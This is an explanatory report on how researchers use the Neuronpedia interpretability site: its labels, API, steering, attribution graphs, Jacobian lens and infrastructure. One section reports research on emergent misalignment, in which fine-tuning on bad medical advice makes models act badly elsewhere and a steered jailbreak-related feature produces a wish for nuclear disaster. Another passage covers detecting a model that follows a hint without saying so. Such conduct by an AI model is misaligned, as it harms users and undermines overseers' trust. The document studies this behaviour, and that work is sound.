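The site saved all three groups from running a model over millions of tokens to find which passages activate a few features. It did not replace their main analysis, because they were already working with SAE features.

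### Labels as training data

Neuronpedia's labels are also useful in bulk as training data. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 models to label a feature from its decoder direction alone. They added this direction to the model's activations at one layer while the model read a fixed prompt, and trained the later layers to write Neuronpedia's label for that feature. The trained model resembles the verbalizer in an NLA, except that it learns from single features instead of complete activations.

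Because the labels vary in reliability, the researchers first had a language model filter them. The model rated whether a feature's texts share a pattern, whether the label is specific, and whether the texts support the label. This left 12,000 to 48,000 training labels for each SAE.

They then tested the trained models on new features and measured how often the new label agreed with Neuronpedia's. These results are for features whose labels passed the strictest filter:

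| Model and layer | Training labels | Agreement, features from the whole SAE | Agreement, low-numbered features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 7 | 12,000 | 14.6% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 9 | 12,000 | 35.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 16 | 12,000 | 49.2% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 16 | 48,000 | 56.1% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 53 | 12,000 | 20.2% | 46.0% |

A larger model helped more than four times as many labels. Low-numbered features were easier to label, probably because Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training, which pushes general concepts into the first features. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with the reference does not prove that a label is correct, because the reference is also a guess based on activating texts.

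The same problem affects other papers that use the site's labels as a standard. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trained its models on the default labels, written by GPT-4o-mini, and compared the results with labels on the site by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) calls Neuronpedia's labels "gold", the usual term for reference answers, though it also scored their accuracy by simulation. *Circuit Insights* (2025) used the labels as a baseline but noted that, to its researchers' knowledge, the exact procedure behind them was not documented in detail.

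The labels can also change. In November 2025, Neuronpedia updated many Gemma Scope labels using its general explainer. Two papers that use "Neuronpedia's labels" for the same SAE as a baseline may therefore have used different labels.

Without the site, each group would have had to label thousands of features itself. Writing 48,000 labels costs only around $10 at the price Paulo and colleagues reported. The larger job is running a model with up to 27 billion parameters over a big text sample and storing the passages that activate each feature most strongly.

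### Experiments through the API

Researchers can also run experiments on the site's servers. *SAGE* (2025) uses copies of GPT-5 to explain a feature, with separate roles for proposing explanations, designing tests, analysing results and reviewing them. The system takes the passages that activate the feature most strongly from its Neuronpedia page and measures activations through the API.

The researchers compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's usual labelling method. They gave both methods the same passages, language model and test sentences, so neither had the advantage of better evidence or a stronger model. Without a shared site, the researchers would have had to build both sides of the comparison themselves.

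Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025) used Neuronpedia's steering and search functions in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* to test whether steering could stop Gemma 2 9B from reciting memorised text. They asked the model for the opening lines of 40 well-known books while steering with randomly chosen features at various layers and strengths.

They scored each reply by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the reply and the original, then dividing its length by the length of the original. For example, a reply that contains five words of a 20-word opening in the right order scores 0.25. They also asked the model to paraphrase 50 sentences to check that it could still write properly.

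Suri and colleagues report that steering suppressed memorised text with little damage to the model's other abilities. But they chose features at random, so the result doesn't show that any particular feature controls memorisation. Exact recall requires every word to be right, so pushing activations in almost any direction may disrupt it before spoiling a paraphrase, which can be worded in many ways.

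Random trials suit a hosted tool because they consist of many short runs and need little code. To run them on their own machine, the researchers would have needed a GPU with room for the SAEs and a 9-billion-parameter model, which takes up about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The hosted tool's disadvantage is speed, since at the current limit of 240 steering requests an hour, testing one feature at one strength on all 40 books takes ten minutes.

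### Probe prompting

Attribution graphs take much longer to interpret than to generate. An experienced reader needs about two hours for one prompt, according to an estimate that Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, take from a panel discussion on Neuronpedia's podcast. Their method automates the slowest part, which is putting features into groups:

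1. Neuronpedia's API generates a graph, usually with 600 to 5,000 features. For large batches, the software keeps the features that account for 95% of the influence, which leaves 200 to 700.
2. A language model picks out the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five new prompts about them, with similar wording.
3. The API measures how active each feature is on every token of the new prompts.
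4. Fixed rules give each feature a role and a name, based on where its activation peaks.
5. The software merges features that have the same role and name.

Feature 74108 in layer 20 shows why the extra prompts help. In the Dallas prompt, it peaks on the word "is", so it could be a detector for "is". In the extra prompts, it also peaks on "the" and "as". Its highest activation, about 63, falls on "the" just before "capital". Under the rules, it therefore gets the name "Say (capital)".

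The software uses a different rule for content words. It treats a feature as a detector for a word, such as "Texas", if the feature peaks on that word in at least 80% of the prompts and on no other word.

Birardi and Paulo compared their groups for the Dallas prompt with a subgraph that somebody had made by hand and published on Neuronpedia:

| | Probe prompting | Made by hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
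| Features | 458 | 21 |
| Groups | 8 | 5 |
| Completeness | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Replacement score | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Successful swaps to "Austin" | 40 of 49 | 38 of 49 |

Probe prompting does better on both graph scores, but it kept more than 20 times as many features. Leaving features out lowers both scores, so a selection that large would probably score well even if the features were poorly grouped. Its selection is also compact only in the number of groups.

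The swaps are a better test. For each of the other 49 states, the researchers suppressed that state's features and amplified those for Texas, then checked whether the model answered "Austin". Swapping random features never worked, and swapping features chosen only by their influence worked for at most six states. Groups made by hand used far fewer features than the automatic ones and did almost as well. So the main benefit of probe prompting is saving time, rather than grouping features better than a person would.

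The time saved made a much larger experiment practical. The researchers swapped every state for every other and tried three more subjects with the same rules:

| Question | Pairs | Probe prompting | Random features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
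| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These percentages are somewhat inflated because, for every pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of concepts, searched for a strength that worked, and counted the best result. They tested the random features the same way, so the large gap for capitals and books is still convincing. The weak result for paintings could come from the grouping, the graphs or the transcoders, and the study doesn't show which. All four subjects also involve two-step factual questions in English, and the rules depend on a list of 87 English function words.

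Neuronpedia made this work easier, but the method doesn't depend on it. The software for computing graphs is free, and Birardi and Paulo report that one L4, a modest data-centre GPU, can process a single city in 14 to 24 minutes. All 50 states would take 12 to 20 hours. Running the study's 44,596 interventions on the site would have taken almost eight days at the ordinary steering limit if each needed one request.

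### Letting a language model group the features

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tried a simpler approach without extra prompts. They gave GPT-5 mini five activating texts from Neuronpedia for each feature, along with the feature's top and bottom output tokens, and had it write a description. The model then sorted the descriptions into groups. This cost around 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585.

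The method found the middle step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. It missed the relevant features in two of the other three, and the graph for the third didn't contain any.

The researchers also compared the automatic groups with human groups from 15 hand-annotated graphs. In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick which of ten features belonged to the group. It was right 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% for automatic groups of similar size. In a second test, which used activating texts instead of feature descriptions, it scored 82% for both. Groups may score well on the first test just because their features' descriptions sound alike, even if the features do different jobs. On arithmetic prompts, the automatic groups were too coarse to show structure that researchers already knew about.

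At these prices, researchers can look through graphs without knowing in advance what they want to find. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, which would cost about $50 at 5 cents each. Annotating them by hand would take at least 1,000 hours, at one to two hours per graph. A language model narrowed the graphs down to ten, and the researchers found two of them interesting.

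One was for the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma 2 2B continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text doesn't mention water, and the model went on to write about the Flathead River. The researchers suggest the model was planning ahead. But "North Fork" is a common name for part of a river, so the features may just have helped produce the word "Fork".

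This study computed its graphs with the circuit-tracer library and took only the activating texts from Neuronpedia. Other projects use the site's file format. Lin and colleagues describe one, Michael J. Kenney's circuit-motifs, which can load any graph in that format and search it for small recurring patterns of connections, a technique from systems biology.

### Misaligned personas in open models

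In some cases, Neuronpedia has been more useful for checking research than for doing it. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, studied emergent misalignment. This is an effect in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations too. Arditi and Chen looked for features behind the effect in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They stopped pursuing the idea after learning of similar work at OpenAI, whose researchers traced the effect in GPT-4o to a few features for undesirable characters. Outsiders cannot inspect GPT-4o, but anyone can download the two models that Arditi and Chen studied. Their work had five steps:

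1. They trained SAEs with 131,072 features on each model.
2. They fine-tuned copies of the models on bad medical advice.
3. They averaged the activations just before a reply, in the original and the fine-tuned model, and subtracted one average from the other.
4. They compared this difference with every feature's direction and kept the 200 closest matches in each layer.
5. They examined these features through activating texts, labels by Claude and steering, and selected ten for each model.

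Feature 87027 in layer 11 of Llama, for example, is active on jailbreak prompts with instructions to play an evil character. When the researchers steered the model with this feature and offered it one wish, it generated a wish for a nuclear disaster. Removing the ten features from one layer significantly reduced the rate of misaligned answers, but not to zero.

The features separate good training from bad less cleanly than the examples suggest. Arditi and Chen were surprised that training the models on good data also strengthened the ten features, though less than training on bad data did. They had also picked the features by hand from a list of 200, partly for their effect on misalignment.

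The researchers did this work in May 2025 on their own equipment, without Neuronpedia, which began hosting the SAEs on 12 September. Hosting them made the results easier for other people to examine. The original post shows a few steered replies, while visitors to the site can steer Llama with the same feature and ask different questions. By November 2025, the site had pages for seven layers of both models, although it listed live inference and steering only for Llama.

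A reader doing this independently would have to download the model and the SAE, find a GPU with more than 16 gigabytes of memory, and write code for steering. Reproducing the activating texts would take much more work, because Arditi and Chen ran the models on a million text samples to find them.

### Reusing the Jacobian lens

Neuronpedia saved many people a step in using the Jacobian lens, a method from Anthropic that translates a model's activations into words the model may be about to use. Before applying the method to a new model, researchers have to fit a lens, which means computing a set of matrices for that model from sample texts.

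Anthropic released the method on Monday, 6 July 2026. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) reports that by Friday, visitors to Neuronpedia could use it on 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. The site also offered fitted lenses to download for 36 models, the largest a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and invited people to contribute more. When one researcher wrote online that he planned to make a set of lenses for his team's models and hoped to see some on Neuronpedia, somebody replied that the site had already done it.

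Others soon built on these files. *Jacobian Lens Playground* is a separate website where people chat with a model and see which words the lens finds in its latest reply. It uses Neuronpedia's fitted lenses and adds a comparison with the logit lens. The site hides lenses that Neuronpedia fitted to base models, such as those for Gemma 4, because they would not be valid for the chat versions.

Another user tested whether the lens for Qwen2.5 7B could detect when a model had followed a hint without saying so. The lens scored 0.746 on new examples, compared with 0.690 for a baseline that used only which words appeared in the text. The difference was smaller than the margin the user had set in advance, so the test did not show that the lens adds anything to reading the transcript. This was a single informal test, but the user could run it soon after the release because the lens already existed.

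Hugging Face, the website where Neuronpedia stores the files, does not track their downloads, so it is unclear how common such reuse is.

One replication, by a self-described beginner, tested the method on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium without using Neuronpedia or its lenses. The method did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of the first model and 22 of 23 in the second. The author wrote a new implementation to run on an Intel Mac and fitted the lenses with at most 150 text sequences, while the released ones use 1,000. The result is therefore not evidence against the shared lenses. It may also be weak evidence about larger models, because the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

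Fitting a lens doesn't take much computation. *Jacobian Lens Playground* recommends about 100 prompts for a first version, and researchers with an early copy of Anthropic's paper used 25 for a model with 27 billion parameters. The shared files mostly save people from repeating the same GPU job and from making mistakes in it.

### Laboratories that publish through the site

Companies and research groups also use Neuronpedia to present their own work, most prominently Google DeepMind with Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2. Most of the papers above that looked up features or collected labels relied on one of these collections. If a laboratory released only the weights of its SAEs, other researchers would have to produce the activating texts and labels themselves.

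Neuronpedia may process only part of a collection. In November 2025, for example, it added pages for only three layers of Gemma 2 27B.

A release can need a good deal of engineering. In April 2026, the site published a viewer for an experimental OpenAI model that writes Python code and has most of its weights set to zero. Lin and colleagues describe three changes they had to make:

- In this model, negative activations carry meaning as well as positive ones, so the pages show both. One neuron is most strongly positive on the keyword "for" and most strongly negative on the function "sorted".
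- The usual labelling methods produced vague labels such as "snippets of code", so they wrote a method for Python, which gives labels like "for loop and its iterable".
- Ordinary Python files contain comments and names that the model never saw in training, so they prepared a simplified set of texts.

They also warned that the work was not yet fully validated and that researchers should be careful with it. Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim had already published Weightpedia, a separate online reference for the individual weights of the same model.

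### Teaching

The map of Gemma Scope features mentioned earlier belongs to an interactive lesson by Google PAIR, in which Hussein and colleagues explain an SAE step by step. Using simple illustrations, readers label a unit from its activating examples and strengthen a feature for cats to see how a reply changes. The lesson ends with the Gemma Scope demonstration on Neuronpedia, where readers can steer a real model at different strengths.

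PAIR needed Neuronpedia only for the last part of the lesson. Without it, PAIR would have needed its own server to run a model for every visitor. It is unclear how many readers reach that part, or whether steering teaches them more than the illustrations do.

Neuronpedia also produces teaching material, including a video series on reading attribution graphs. In April 2026 it opened Interpretability Explorer, a directory of tools, papers and replications that anyone can contribute to. Zach Goldfine wrote software for replicating interpretability papers while taking an online course in the subject, and Lin and colleagues plan to list the replications it produces.

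### Work that depended on Neuronpedia

Most of these projects would have been possible without the site but would have taken more work. They generally used models small enough for one GPU, with software and weights that are free to download. There are fewer examples of research that needed Neuronpedia.

The clearest example is a study of the site's own data. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) looks for shortcuts in the tests that score labels, meaning patterns in the test material that could give away the answer without the label. The researchers used the API to collect stored fuzzing tests for 550 features in GPT-2 Small and 12 in Gemma 2 2B. For each GPT-2 feature, they had the label and the test's 25 passages. Without these records, they could have shown that such shortcuts are possible, but not whether they occur in the tests Neuronpedia ran. They still had to infer which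 version of the scoring code the site had used.

Neuronpedia also made large models easier to study. In November 2025, it began running Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE by Goodfire, in time for researchers who were replying to reviewers at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. At two bytes per parameter, the model's weights take up 140 gigabytes, too much for a single H100 GPU. Researchers without several such GPUs could now measure the activations of the SAE's features, four prompts at a time and up to 256 tokens per prompt. Otherwise, they would often have had to use a smaller model.

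Researchers also had few alternatives. *ConceptTracer* (2026), which introduces a tool for exploring individual neurons, describes Neuronpedia as the only other application its researchers knew of for exploring a model's representations interactively. They built their own partly because Neuronpedia focused on SAE features rather than individual neurons, a gap the site later narrowed by releasing 8.6 million neurons.

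## What depends on the hosted site, and what can be copied?

Anyone can copy Neuronpedia's code and most of its data. The hosted site still supplies the GPUs for live experiments, the default labels, and the web addresses that papers cite. Its team also decides which SAEs to add.

### The parts of the site

Neuronpedia consists of several programs that can run separately. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has an April 2026 copy of the project's README, the file that explains how to set it up. The README lists four main parts:

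| Part | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Web application | Serves the pages and the public API |
| Database | Stores features, activations, labels, user accounts and lists |
| Inference servers | Run the models for steering, live tests and search by inference |
| Auto-interp service | Writes and scores labels, using EleutherAI's software |

Another program, the graph server, runs the circuit-tracer library to make attribution graphs.

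When a visitor opens the page for feature 7013, the web application reads the stored passages and labels from the database without running a model. If the visitor then tests a new sentence, the web application sends it to the inference server for GPT-2 Small, which returns the activations. Each model needs its own inference server, so live tools cost much more to keep online than stored pages. Neuronpedia therefore allows steering for only some of the models it lists.

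The programs exchange data through interfaces described in OpenAPI, a standard format for specifying which requests a program accepts and what it returns. A developer who wants to run models differently can write a new inference server that accepts the same requests and keep the rest of the site. The project also uses these descriptions to generate Python and TypeScript code for sending requests. Streaming, where a reply arrives piece by piece, is an exception because OpenAPI doesn't officially support it.

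### Running a private copy

Neuronpedia released its code in March 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the software if they keep the copyright notice. Lin suggested that research groups could load their own SAEs into a private copy, or build new products from parts of the site. His example was Steerify, a steering app that the coding agent Claude Code built from Neuronpedia's components after a single prompt.

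A private copy of the whole site takes more work. According to the README, the copy's database starts empty, and the owner imports the public data one SAE at a time. A single SAE for GPT-2 Small can take up to an hour, so all 12 in RES-JB could take half a day. The import tool can't resume after an interruption and doesn't check whether the data is complete. A researcher could therefore search a partial copy for a feature, find nothing, and wrongly conclude that the SAE doesn't have it.

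The standard local set-up runs only one inference server at a time. Label search needs an OpenAI API key because it uses the text-embedding-3-large model. If OpenAI withdrew that model, the stored label vectors would be useless for new queries, and somebody would have to recompute them all with another model.

Adding a new SAE to a private copy is harder than importing an existing one. The owner has to:

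1. upload the SAE's weights to Hugging Face
2. add an entry for it to SAELens, a library for training and loading SAEs
3. generate the feature pages, which takes between 30 minutes and a few hours
4. convert the files to Neuronpedia's format
5. ask Neuronpedia's team to put them in its central storage
6. import them from there

The documented way to make a private copy therefore still goes through Neuronpedia. A programmer could presumably load the files straight into the database, but the README doesn't explain how, and this part of it was still "under construction" in April 2026. Lin had warned a year earlier that poor documentation and code structure were the biggest risk to the open-source release.

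By April 2026, GitHub users had forked the project 98 times. A fork is a copy of the code, so this count doesn't show how many people run their own version of the site.

The data is easier to get. Neuronpedia stated in November 2025 that exports of all its data were public. According to its undated documentation page, *API and Exports*, exports are available for only some SAEs, and the others can be obtained by email, usually within 48 hours. That page is probably out of date, since Neuronpedia also announced exports for its new SAEs in May 2026.

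### Rate limits and uploads

Users of Neuronpedia's hosted tools share GPUs, so the site limits how much each person can use the tools. The limit for steering is 240 requests an hour. In May 2026, Lin and Chanin set the limit for NLAs at 120 explanation requests an hour per user, with up to 16 tokens per request, or 1,920 tokens an hour. A 500-token conversation takes 32 requests, so a user could get explanations for every token in three such conversations before having to wait.

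Researchers who need a higher limit can email the team. The increase is presumably free, since Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) states that the project has no method or plans for making money. Lin wrote in August 2026 that faster software would allow higher limits, so the limit of 120 may have changed.

Neuronpedia also saves GPU time by storing the results of steering and of searches by inference. When somebody opens a shared link, the site loads the saved result instead of running the model again, which would add about ten seconds. Lin and Chanin ask researchers who need large amounts of existing data to download the exports rather than request features one by one through the API.

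The rules for adding material depend on what it is:

| Contribution | How it gets onto the site |
| --- | --- |
| SAE | The researcher fills out a short form, and the team adds the SAE partly by hand |
| NLA | The researcher contacts the team |
| Steering vector | A signed-in user uploads it directly |
| Attribution graph | A user uploads it directly, if the model already has an entry or the user creates one |

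Neuronpedia's *Upload Your SAEs* promises a reply within 72 hours but gives no criteria for acceptance. Much of the difference between how the site handles SAEs and steering vectors is probably practical. A steering vector is one list of numbers, while an SAE can need hundreds of thousands of pages and, for live tests, a running model. Even so, the team decides which SAEs most users will find on the site.

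### interp-engine and its speed

In August 2026, Neuronpedia released interp-engine, the open-source software that now runs its models. It handles the site's steering, activations, circuit tracing, NLAs and Jacobian lens (Lin, 2026, *Introducing interp-engine*). A tool called GPU Sizer helps people choose hardware for running it themselves.

Speed matters because interpretability research often requires running a model on huge amounts of text. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* gives the example of collecting activations on 3 billion tokens. At 100 tokens per second, this would take about a year, but at 20,000 it would take less than two days.

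interp-engine gets its speed from vLLM, a program for serving language models to many users at once. vLLM makes it harder to read or change activations, because it combines tokens from different users' requests into one batch. Software that adds steering has to change only the tokens that belong to the right request.

Lin reports that when running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, interp-engine processes over 40 times as many tokens per second as Hugging Face's Transformers, the standard library for running open models. In a demonstration of the Jacobian lens with the same model, it finished about seven times as fast. The first figure is probably higher because it measures total output across many requests handled together.

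Both figures come from the developer and compare interp-engine with a library that isn't mainly designed for fast serving. A comparison with *vLLM-Lens* or *vLLM Hook*, which also add interpretability functions to vLLM, would be more useful to researchers choosing an engine.

### Why standard points help

A hook point is a named place in a model's computation where software can read or change an activation. interp-engine provides 34 standard hook points across all the architectures it supports, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4.

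Without standard names, it's easy to compare the wrong things. Bloom's layer 9 SAE for GPT-2 Small reads the residual stream before layer 9 runs, but Neuronpedia lists a layer 31 Gemma Scope SAE as reading it *after* layer 31. So "the residual stream at layer 9" could mean the vector before or after that layer.

MLP outputs cause a similar problem. GPT-2 adds an MLP's output directly to the residual stream, while Gemma 2 rescales it first. Suppose a Gemma MLP produces a vector of length 50, which the model rescales to length 5. Somebody who measured the vector before rescaling would overestimate the MLP's contribution by a factor of ten. A researcher can choose the same point in every model if the points before and after rescaling have separate names.

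Dumas (2025) explains in *nnterp* why existing tools made this difficult. TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, gives different models a consistent interface, but it requires rewriting each architecture by hand, and the rewritten model's numbers can differ from the original's. Another library, NNsight, runs the original Hugging Face model but leaves the differences between architectures in place. Dumas built nnterp to add standard names to NNsight without rewriting the models.

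Models that share names for their parts can still differ in structure. Some newer models, which interp-engine also supports, have several parallel residual streams. In such a model, "the residual stream after layer 10" is several vectors instead of the single one in GPT-2, so researchers still have to decide how to compare them fairly.

### How a shared error could spread

Because Neuronpedia uses the same engine for all these tools, one mistake in it could affect many results. If interp-engine read Gemma's MLP outputs before the rescaling instead of after, every tool that used those outputs would receive the wrong vectors. Two researchers who ran the same experiment on Neuronpedia would get the same result and might take their agreement as confirmation.

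This kind of error can be hard to notice because reading an activation doesn't change the model's text, so the answers can look normal even when the engine returns the wrong vector. A useful test therefore has to compare the activations themselves.

Lin reports that the developers validated more than 50 models by comparing interp-engine with other interpretability engines and with Transformers, and that they plan to repeat the tests periodically. They found incorrect outputs in other engines and helped fix several of them, which suggests that the tests can catch real errors in software researchers already use. The test scripts are public, so others can check the results.

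Repeating the key measurement with separate software would still be sensible for an important finding. NNsight or nnterp would be a better choice than vLLM-Lens, because an error in vLLM itself could affect both vLLM-Lens and interp-engine.

### When a cited label changes

The labels on a feature page can change after a paper cites it, as many Gemma Scope labels did in November 2025. Neuronpedia's announcement of the update lists these SAEs, apart from new pages for Gemma 2 27B:

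| Model | Features per SAE | Layers | Total features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 and 65,536 | 16, 18, 20, 22, 24 | 409,600 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16,384 and 131,072 | 24, 26, 28, 30, 32 | 737,280 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 16,384 and 131,072 | 9, 20, 31 | 442,368 |

Together, these SAEs have about 1.6 million features. Fewer labels may have changed, because Neuronpedia doesn't state that it relabelled every feature.

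A paper that quoted one of these labels in early 2025 may now link to a page with different wording. The change could also affect new experiments. AxBench, for example, took its steering concepts from Neuronpedia's labels, including those for layers 20 and 31 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Someone who collected the labels for those layers again could test different concepts.

Comparisons between layers are also less reliable. In Gemma 2 2B, the update covered layers 16 and 18 but not layer 17. If the labels for layer 17 looked less abstract than those for layers 16 and 18, the reason could be the older labelling method rather than anything in the model.

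It is unclear whether the replaced labels are still available. The database can store several labels for one feature. For example, a feature in layer 31 of the Gemma 2 9B base model has one label by Claude 3.7 Sonnet about engine displacement and another by Claude Haiku 4.5 that adds horsepower and transmissions. But the update didn't include that SAE, so the feature's page doesn't show what happened to the labels Neuronpedia replaced. The announcement mentions public exports but doesn't specify whether they include earlier versions.

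It is safest for researchers to save the labels they use, with the date, the method and the labelling model. Since November 2025, the site has offered a download for attribution graphs that includes the labels. Recording the feature's full identifier also helps, because the identifier still refers to the same direction in the same SAE when the label changes.

### What happens if a service closes

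Goodfire has already withdrawn support for a similar service. In September 2024 it launched a demonstration website where people could chat with Llama 3 8B, see which features had most influenced the reply, and strengthen or weaken them. In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* saying that the demonstration and its API "have been deprecated", so researchers can no longer rely on them to repeat an earlier experiment.

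Goodfire had also published the weights of SAEs for Llama models on Hugging Face, although the example notebooks used its API. Neuronpedia hosts the SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, so people can still use it without Goodfire's service, but they would have to change any code written for Goodfire's API.

If Neuronpedia closed, researchers could recover part of the site from its public code and exports. Neuronpedia also keeps some model weights on Hugging Face, where its account listed 35 models in mid-2026. Researchers could use a feature's identifier to find the same feature in a new copy of the site.

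The links in papers would stop working unless the new operator also took over the web address. Shared steering chats might disappear too, since they are saved in the site's database and Neuronpedia describes its exports as containing activations, labels and metadata. Neuronpedia's terms offer no warranty, so users have no guarantee that links will last. Some outside pages depend completely on the site. For example, Goodfire's page for the circuit-tracing post by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues only redirects readers to Neuronpedia.

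### Who pays for the site

Decode Research operates Neuronpedia. Its fiscal sponsor, Ashgro, receives and manages donations on the project's behalf. Neuronpedia's home page lists Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund among the site's supporters, without giving amounts. Lin also thanked the Survival & Flourishing Fund in 2025. Anthropic both funds the site and publishes through it. In autumn 2026, three of the nine releases featured on the home page came from Anthropic and two from its Fellows programme.

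## Does one platform shape which questions researchers ask?

A website that makes some experiments much easier than others could lead researchers to do more of the easy ones. This would be a case of the streetlight effect, named after a joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. Neuronpedia could have such an effect in four ways:

- Its stored data could draw researchers to the models it covers.
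- Its pages for single features could make the feature the usual unit of study.
- The layout of those pages could set what researchers accept as evidence.
- Its list of featured releases could direct attention to certain methods.

The evidence for all four consists of individual cases, which can show that an influence is plausible but not how many papers would have been different without the site.

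### Ready data and the choice of model

The clearest example comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a paper critical of SAEs by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025). For one of their experiments on Gemma 2 9B, they chose an SAE with about 131,000 features because Neuronpedia had labels for it. The labels probably didn't affect their choice of model, since Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope offered many SAEs for Gemma 2 9B independently of the site.

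GPT-2 Small had an early advantage. According to a 2024 reply under *Announcing Neuronpedia*, a new SAE would take one or two weeks to appear on the site, possibly days if it closely resembled those already there, and longer if it was for a model other than GPT-2 Small. The team also planned to use its upload form to notice when many people had SAEs for the same model, so that it could add those SAEs at the same time. Researchers who worked on the most popular model could therefore get their pages sooner, which may have made that model even more popular.

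Gemma 2 2B had a similar advantage in circuit tracing. Until early August 2025, visitors could generate graphs on the site only for that model, so anyone who wanted to trace a different one had to write code.

But researchers have other reasons to use these two models, which are small enough to run with little compute and have public SAEs. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026), a beginner's test of the Jacobian lens, used GPT-2 but did not rely on the site's data. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) tested a new method on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. All three are on Neuronpedia, but Liu and Han also needed models with public SAEs to compare with their method. Models are usually added to Neuronpedia because they have public SAEs, so the SAEs could explain both why the site hosts a model and why researchers choose it.

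Neuronpedia now covers many more models, but about half the entries on its model list are versions of Gemma. Gemma has 21 entries, and Alibaba's Qwen has another 12.

Newer models also tend to have fewer layers on the site. In June 2026, Lin and Chanin listed 14 new SAEs for 14 models. Each covers a single layer, usually near the middle of the model, such as layer 11 of the 24 in Qwen 3.5 0.8B. Someone who relied on these pages could study what a model represents at that layer, but not how this changes from layer to layer. The effect can be mild, though. *The Grounding Gap* had to link to substitute features because the site lacked some layers, but this didn't change its analysis.

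### Single features as the unit of study

The best evidence that ready pages favour single features also comes from Kantamneni and Engels. They were looking for mistakes in datasets, including one that tests whether a classifier can tell human text from ChatGPT text. One SAE feature separated the two quite well, but it was mainly active on full stops and other punctuation. They then found that the AI text in the dataset more often ended with a full stop, while the human text more often ended with a space. A classifier could therefore get many answers right without learning anything about writing style.

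The researchers later found the same flaw without an SAE. They trained an ordinary probe on the model's activations and ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text, where it responded most strongly to punctuation. But *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025) reports that the work was "considerably easier" with existing SAE infrastructure such as Neuronpedia. The researchers also doubt that the probe would have revealed a flaw that was only the second or third most important pattern in the data.

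Two methods led to the same finding, and the shared site made one of them easier. That would give researchers a practical reason to study features even if features were no better than the alternative. This example doesn't show how often researchers choose features for that reason.

There is also evidence that people study other units even when the site doesn't support them. Liu and colleagues published *NeuronScope* in January 2026, ten months before Neuronpedia's big release of neurons, and *ConceptTracer* introduced its own tool for exploring neurons.

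Single features are hard to work with for some questions, especially those about long conversations. With 50 active features per token, a reply of 500 tokens has 25,000 activations to interpret, and many of them concern grammar or particular words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an alternative from the company's Fellows programme, which is to average the residual stream over a whole conversational turn and train an SAE on the averages. The same reply would then have about 50 activations.

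The researchers compared the two kinds of SAE on Qwen2.5 7B. In one conversation, the model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. When a language model judged which features described a turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged ones 77% of the time. The turn-averaged features were worse for identifying one turn among ten (74% correct, against 95% for the ordinary features), because ordinary features often contain the turn's exact words.

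A turn-averaged feature wouldn't fit easily on a standard Neuronpedia page because it has one activation for the whole turn, with no individual tokens to highlight. This doesn't mean that the page design has held such work back, since Anthropic developed the method anyway. Its researchers described the results as preliminary.

### What the page layout treats as evidence

Neuronpedia gives every feature its own page, which makes all features look equally important. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out a related problem with label scores. Researchers usually average them over all features, so a feature active on one token in 10,000 counts as much as one active on a fifth of all tokens.

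Consider an invented SAE with two kinds of features:

| Features | Share of tokens on which each is active | Label score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9,900 | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 20% | 0.5 |

The unweighted average is 0.90, and almost every page a visitor opened at random would make sense. But an average token activates about 20 of the common features and only one of the rare ones. Weighting each feature by how often it is active lowers the average to 0.52.

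Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both averages. They also note that when someone types an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, some of the active features don't match a clear explanation. Users can therefore find a problem through the site's search by inference that they would miss by browsing its pages.

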